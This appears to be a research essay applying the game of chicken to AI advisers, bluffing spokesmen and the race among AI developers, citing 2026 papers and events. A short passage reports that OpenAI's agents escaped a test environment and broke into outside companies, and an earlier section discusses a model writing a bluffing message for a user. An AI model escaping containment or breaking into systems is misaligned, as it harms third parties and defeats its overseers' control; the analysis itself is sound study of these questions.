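AI developers set their own rules for their models in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers tentative draft text for such documents. Under the draft, the model is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". It should be honest with the user, disagree more readily when the stakes are high, and question whether the user is deciding too fast or alone. If the user still wants its help after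 it disagrees, it should help unless that would break its rules against causing harm.

In effect, this requires the model to be candid with the user in private, but the draft does not cover what the model may tell the user's rival. After hearing an honest estimate of the danger, a user could ask for a message that feigns resolve. The model would state its objection and write the message unless its rules on harm forbade it. In one of Forethought's examples, the head of an AI company who is weighing a pause in development is advised to consider publishing the conditions under which the company would stop. That is more openness than a player in chicken might like, because rivals would read the conditions too.

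A developer's rule on bluffing has a wider effect than one spokesman's honesty because it applies to everyone who uses the model. Suppose 30% of principals will really hold firm and, as in the payoff table, the rival yields only if it thinks the chance of firmness is above 40%. If the model announces firmness only when it is true, the rival yields to every announcement. If it makes the same announcement for anyone who asks, the rival learns nothing from it and holds firm, so the resolute principals lose the advantage an honest spokesman would have given them. The rule can allow some bluffing and still protect them, because the rival keeps yielding until the model bluffs for about 64% of the principals who would not hold firm. Above that share, the rival stops yielding to any of the announcements, including the true ones.

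### Asking the rival's adviser

If a player consults a widely available AI model, the rival can ask the same model the same question as often as it likes, including whatever it knows of the player's position. A foreign government cannot ask a minister's adviser what advice they gave. No study described here tests how well a rival can learn a player's advice by questioning the same model, so the example below is reasoning from the payoff table.

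Suppose half of all principals are frightened and would lose 15 in a collision, while the other half have the original payoffs. The rival doesn't know which kind it faces. Suppose also that 15% of rivals are reckless and the rest are ordinary. If ordinary rivals yield, a principal meets a firm rival 15% of the time. A candid adviser therefore tells frightened principals, whose critical risk is 1/10, to yield, and tells the others to hold firm. An ordinary rival then has an even chance of meeting a firm principal, which is above its critical risk of 2/5, so it yields. Frightened principals get an average payoff of 6.4.

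Suppose ordinary rivals can consult the model, and its answer matches the advice the principal received 80% of the time. A rival that gets the answer "yield" estimates a 20% chance that the principal will hold firm, so the rival holds firm. Frightened principals then meet a firm rival 83% of the time, and their average payoff is 3.7. The other principals' average payoff also falls, from 7.65 to 6.1, because wrong guesses lead to collisions. The model's guess only needs to be right more than 60% of the time to change the rival's move.

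The accuracy of the rival's guesses depends on what the advice is based on. If it depends on a fact that only the principal knows, such as how much a collision would hurt, the rival's question will lack that fact and the answer will be of little use. If the model tends to advise caution whoever is asking, the rival can measure that tendency by asking many times. In Payne's results, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently with a deadline, so a rival who left the principal's deadline out of the question might get the wrong answer.

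Sorokin and Winter's case for candid private advice assumes that neither side can infer anything about what the other has learned. That assumption is weaker when the other side can guess a model's advice, even if nobody leaks it or lies. A principal can restore some secrecy by giving the model private facts, and an honest adviser can warn that the other side could easily get its answer to the public version of the question.

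The closest theoretical work is about people who anticipate an AI model's advice for reasons other than exploiting it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an adviser who expects the client to consult a personal AI model as well shifts the recommendation in the opposite direction to offset the AI's advice. The shift is small if clients seldom consult the AI. A rival could anticipate the AI's advice in the same way to exploit it.

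In *Who Is Really Playing?*, Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) consider AI providers that advise many people on both sides of the same game. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients. They prove that sharing an adviser changes the one-shot equilibrium only if some provider advises more than one role. They do not work through chicken, but their method applies to it. Suppose one provider advises 90% of the players in each role and another advises 10%. The large provider tells all its clients to yield, because they mostly meet each other, while the small one tells all its clients to hold firm. The large provider's clients get an average payoff of 6.6 and the small one's get 8.1.

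Shaki and colleagues assume that clients follow the advice. A client of the large provider who knew these shares would face a firm rival only 10% of the time, and could raise their average payoff from 6.6 to 8.1 by ignoring the advice. A provider that serves its clients as a group therefore does not always give each of them the best advice, and a go-between who announces the odds would have to take this into account.

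### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test what happens when a rival can guess a player's advice by having pairs of people play chicken for money. One player in each pair would learn privately what a collision would cost them and take advice from a language model. The researchers would randomly give the rival the same model, a different one or none, and tell both players which. They would record how often the rival guessed the advice correctly, how often the rival held firm, and how much frightened players earned. A collision should cost players money they already have, unlike in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in how often rivals hold firm would take about 385 pairs per group by the usual statistical standards.

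The same set-up could test spokesmen. The model would handle the rival's questions under one of three rules that both players know: tell the truth, decline every question about the principal's limits, or bluff when the principal asks it to. If frightened players did as well with a model that always declined as with one that bluffed, they would not need a model that lies. If they did better with the bluffing model, the researchers would still have to check how much resolute players lost because rivals had stopped believing their true threats.

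## Whether caution among AI developers makes rivals yield or press on

An AI developer that admits to fearing its own technology may be inviting its rivals to press on. That would follow if developers were playing chicken, where a player whom the rival knows to be afraid is easier to push around. For a developer, holding firm means building and deploying more capable systems as fast as it can, and yielding means slowing down. The race is a game of chicken only if all of these are true:

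- Disaster happens only if both sides hold firm.
- A side that yields escapes the disaster.
- Each side would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

### When a race stops being chicken

Suppose one developer can cause a disaster on its own that harms only itself, for example because its systems fail and the company collapses. With the original payoffs and a disaster worth −15, a developer that presses on while its rival yields averages 9 − 24r, where r is the chance of disaster. When r is above 1/12, that is less than the 7 it gets when both yield, so it should yield whatever the rival does. Nobody then gains by seeming reckless, because the rival will yield anyway. An adviser who tells the truth about r, in private or in public, protects whoever hears it.

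Now suppose the disaster reaches everyone, including a side that yielded, and any race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, whether one side or both press on. If the race ends well, a lone racer gets 9 and the side that yielded gets 3, while two racers each have an even chance of getting 9 or 3, for an average of 6. If both sides yield, each gets 7.

| Payoff from disaster | Against a firm rival: hold firm, yield | Against a yielding rival: hold firm, yield | How sure a player must be that the rival will yield before yielding too |
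|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4, 2.7 | 8.1, 7 | Never yields |
| −15 | 3.9, 1.2 | 6.6, 7 | 87% |
| −60 | −0.6, −3.3 | 2.1, 7 | 36% |

If the rival presses on, pressing on too is better by 2.7 points in every row, because the player bears the same risk of disaster either way. So even a frightened player presses on against such a rival, who gains nothing by discovering the fear. Fear matters only if the rival might yield. When the disaster is bad enough, a player would rather both sides yield than press on alone, and the worse it is, the less the player has to trust the rival to yield. Public honesty about the danger helps both sides here, although a player who expects the rival to press on will still press on.

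A state may believe that losing the race means losing its independence. If losing is worth −20 to it and disaster −15, it does better by holding firm whatever the rival does, like the reckless type that never yields. Displays of resolve cannot make it yield, but correcting a mistaken belief about the payoffs might. If it learns that disaster is really worth −30, or that losing is really worth −5, its critical risk becomes 1/6 and the game is chicken again. An adviser to such a state should therefore assess the consequences of losing as carefully as those of disaster.

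### A race that fear does not slow

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, analyses a race in which the disaster reaches everyone. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual work people can. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is worth V and costs I to deploy. It turns out safe with probability π, which rises with the time τ spent on safety research (π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning). If the system is safe, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader gets the rest. If it is unsafe, each player loses D. Their average payoffs are

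leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Each player wants to deploy first as soon as leading pays more than following. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, is in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. The tipping point is

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Waiting does not protect a player, because the rival can deploy instead with the same chance of failure, and the player who waited suffers the same loss.

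Suppose that I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing. The players race to deploy once V reaches 12.5. But the leader breaks even on average only when V reaches 37.5, because it also bears an expected loss from disaster. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If V is 25, the leader loses 10 on average and the follower loses 20, so each would rather lead. If D is 1,000, the break-even value rises to 262.5, but the players still race once V reaches 12.5.

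An adviser who convinces a player that the disaster would be ten times worse therefore doesn't change when that player deploys, but advice about the probability of disaster does. If the chance of a safe system is really 0.4, the tipping point doubles to 25, because a failed system wins no prize.

Advice about the size of the disaster can even speed up the race if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Leading then also keeps the less careful rival from deploying, a benefit worth D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of success. If a player puts its own chance at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the tipping point in the example falls from 12.5 to zero. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and attributes the reasoning behind it to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,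 denies that the company's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. An honest adviser could remove the premium by telling the player that its safety work is no better than its rival's.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't strike first keeps the peace, so its payoff from waiting is about zero and doesn't include D. The worse a war would be, the more a country would have to gain from a first strike to make it worthwhile.

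The weakest point in Tan's argument is that it compares only leading and following. In the example with V at 25, both players would be better off if neither deployed. Tan leaves that option out because the race is already under way and each player takes the rival's acceleration for granted. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND modelled the stage before a race begins and found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the gain from moving first. The table above gives the same result. Whether fear matters therefore depends on whether the players still think they can both stop.

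Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail and proposes changing the payoffs instead. In the example, both players would wait until deployment was worth the full risk to the two of them if the follower were guaranteed 40% of the prize, or if an unsafe leader forfeited 200, twice D. Tan admits that no company could post collateral worth twice the damage of a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller sum would still discourage survivable accidents. Reliable monitoring would also help early on, since a player who can see that the rival is years from deploying has time to be careful. But near the end, a lagging player who saw that the rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

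### Signalling restraint instead of resolve

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a rival that fears losing more than it fears war. Some writers think advanced AI could give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to get its way indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that this is possible, but a foreign government that believed it was might attack before the United States gained that advantage. They ask how the United States could convince such a government that it would not use its lead to threaten other countries' survival.

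The model reverses one by the political scientist James Fearon, in which a state accepts a loss to show that it would fight. In this version, the leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a preventive war. If the leader exploited the rival, the rival would lose 100, while an aggressive leader would gain 50 and a restrained one nothing. The rival should attack if it thinks the leader is more than 10% likely to be aggressive and free to act on it. Cutting that estimate from 12% to 8% would be enough to prevent a war, so the leader does not have to remove every doubt.

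Spending money up front is a poor signal of restraint. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and also gain 50 from exploitation. An aggressive leader can therefore match any payment that a restrained one would make. In Fearon's model, paying a cost can identify a determined state, but here the aggressive leader gains more than the restrained one from looking harmless.

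A penalty for the leader if it breaks its promise can work, provided the penalty is at least 50. Both kinds of leader then make the promise, so the rival still cannot tell them apart, but it no longer needs to because even an aggressive leader would gain nothing by breaking the promise.

The ordinary damage to a country's reputation from breaking a promise to an adversary is probably too small to make it keep its word. American voters may not punish a president for breaking such a promise, and a dominant country may not care what others think of it. AI could also make the country so rich that a penalty that looks large today would seem trivial, and a later government might have different aims.

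Patell and Guest therefore look for arrangements in which a country leading in AI would lose something valuable if it behaved badly. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also try to make itself unable to exploit a rival, for example by building weapons that fire only in response to an attack. The rival would then have to verify that no secret weapons or data centres existed, and that one generation of AI could not help build an unconstrained successor. Patell and Guest call these ideas speculative and suggest combining several weaker measures in the meantime, such as requiring Congress to approve a first strike.

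A leading state, then, gains more by promising caution than by appearing reckless. An honest spokesman can deliver that promise, but rivals have little reason to believe it unless they can check it or the leader would suffer for breaking it, because an aggressive leader would promise the same thing.

Simulated races suggest that rivals are right to be suspicious of professed caution. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games, run between 2020 and 2024, in which people played governments and technology companies. The companies stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally, and deception was common even under agreements to slow down. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which is consistent with players fearing defeat more than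 conflict. The organisers concluded that agreements protecting each state's autonomy were critical to a good outcome. Their evidence is their own recollection of the games, and the players did not face the real consequences of war or defeat.

### Safety policies with an exit

Developers had already made their caution depend on their rivals' conduct. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 included a similar clause, on the grounds that the company would add little to the overall risk if a rival was already creating it.

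This company rule applies Tan's cancellation argument. It would be an odd threat in chicken, where a player whose rival won't yield does better to yield. It makes more sense when the disaster would reach everyone, because yielding then protects nobody.

Under these clauses, a developer that keeps its safeguards can expect the others to keep theirs, and one that drops them loses part of its head start. But a determined rival can see from the clauses that the cautious companies will weaken their safeguards if it weakens its own. The policies alone are not enough to tell which effect is stronger, because a rival that keeps strong safeguards may have wanted them anyway.

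### The calls to slow down in 2026

Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for a way to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by pressing on, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

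The letter asked for a limit on all the companies, so it exposed none of them to the danger that a frightened player faces in chicken. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the employees that AI needed pacing and said his company had helped to shape the letter's language, but his statement did not commit OpenAI to anything.

OpenAI came closer to yielding alone earlier that month. Its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, and Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. The pause could be evidence of whether rivals exploit caution, but Altman's remark does not show how long it lasted or whether anyone used it to catch up. OpenAI may also have paused to fix its agents, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

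Tan had predicted that a limited disaster of this kind would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The incident did change what developers asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited it and AI's growing role in building its own successors as reasons to slow the improvement of AI models. The September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators and asked governments to require other companies to do the same.

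*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. None of them publicly treated Amodei's fear as a weakness to exploit. But endorsements are easy to give, and a company that planned to press on could have given one too.

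David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. That is a fair challenge to a company that says it is afraid, but a refusal would prove less than Sacks suggests, because a company that sincerely feared the technology would also refuse to slow down alone if it expected its rivals to carry on.

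Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gave another reason for distrust. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position benefits the leader most, so observers cannot tell from the request alone whether the leader is frightened or self-interested.

The clearest case of one developer matching another's caution is the use of outside evaluators. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with four outside groups, including METR. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence came between Amodei's essay and the two announcements, and according to Amodei, its voluntary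 commitments encouraged similar steps across the industry. OpenAI may have been responding to the government, to its own July incident or to Anthropic. Evaluators also make a company easier to inspect without slowing it down.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and audits, let the government block training or releases, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal within hours, calling for shared limits and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture.

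Amodei still opposes a general pause, and believes caution spreads through competition for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" would work even if rivals feared nothing. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that job candidates may exaggerate their reasons to please Anthropic. Mowshowitz also argues that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic pushes its rivals to move faster as well as more safely.

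### Caution towards China

Amodei's caution is limited by fear of losing. The September essay says that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian ones, chiefly China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead and create serious security risks. Sacks and others went further, arguing that any slowdown lets China catch up. On both views, losing to China is bad enough to justify continuing to run some risk of disaster.

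There is less evidence of how China has responded. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody there was having a similar change of heart. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

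A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which matters if each side fears the other will strike first. It doesn't require either country to slow down. Amodei also wants to keep American controls on exports of AI chips while the two governments talk, so Chinese officials could reasonably see the offer as an attempt to preserve an American lead. Neither government's announcements show whether they do.

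### What would decide it

Public statements cannot show whether caution is dangerous, because sincere and insincere companies would make the same ones. A developer afraid of its own models, a leader protecting its position and a company hoping to prevent harsher laws would all ask for rules that bind everyone.

A better test would be for one company to slow down alone, after telling its rivals. Anthropic or another developer could adopt the kind of waiting period that Amodei wants in law, and announce that it would wait 90 days before using its next model to build a successor. Evaluators inside the other companies would already have those companies' development schedules, and could record what changed after the announcement. If the developers are playing chicken, we would expect rivals to speed up or cut safety testing to take advantage of the delay. If they want to stop but don't trust each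 other, we would expect some to delay as well. If each was already going as fast as it could, as in Tan's race, we would expect the schedules to stay the same.

Release dates alone would not show whether rivals were responding to a company's caution, since companies can plan a launch months ahead and delay it for unrelated reasons. With only a handful of leading developers, a single trial would be closer to a case study than an experiment. If several companies took turns acting cautiously, in an order chosen by lot, it would be harder to mistake a coincidence for a response.

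The evaluators could also check whether yielding makes anyone safer by comparing how long companies test a model, and how many serious faults they miss, with and without a rival close behind. If the leading company were much more careful without a close rival, a rival would reduce its own risk too by dropping out, and the contest would look more like chicken than Tan assumes.

It is harder to find out what each government thinks losing would mean. Officials in Washington and Beijing may say in public that they could not accept second place while privately believing that they could. Their internal assessments would show whether they think the other side's caution is sincere and whether they have ever planned to exploit it. Outside evaluators have access to American companies but not to either government's files.
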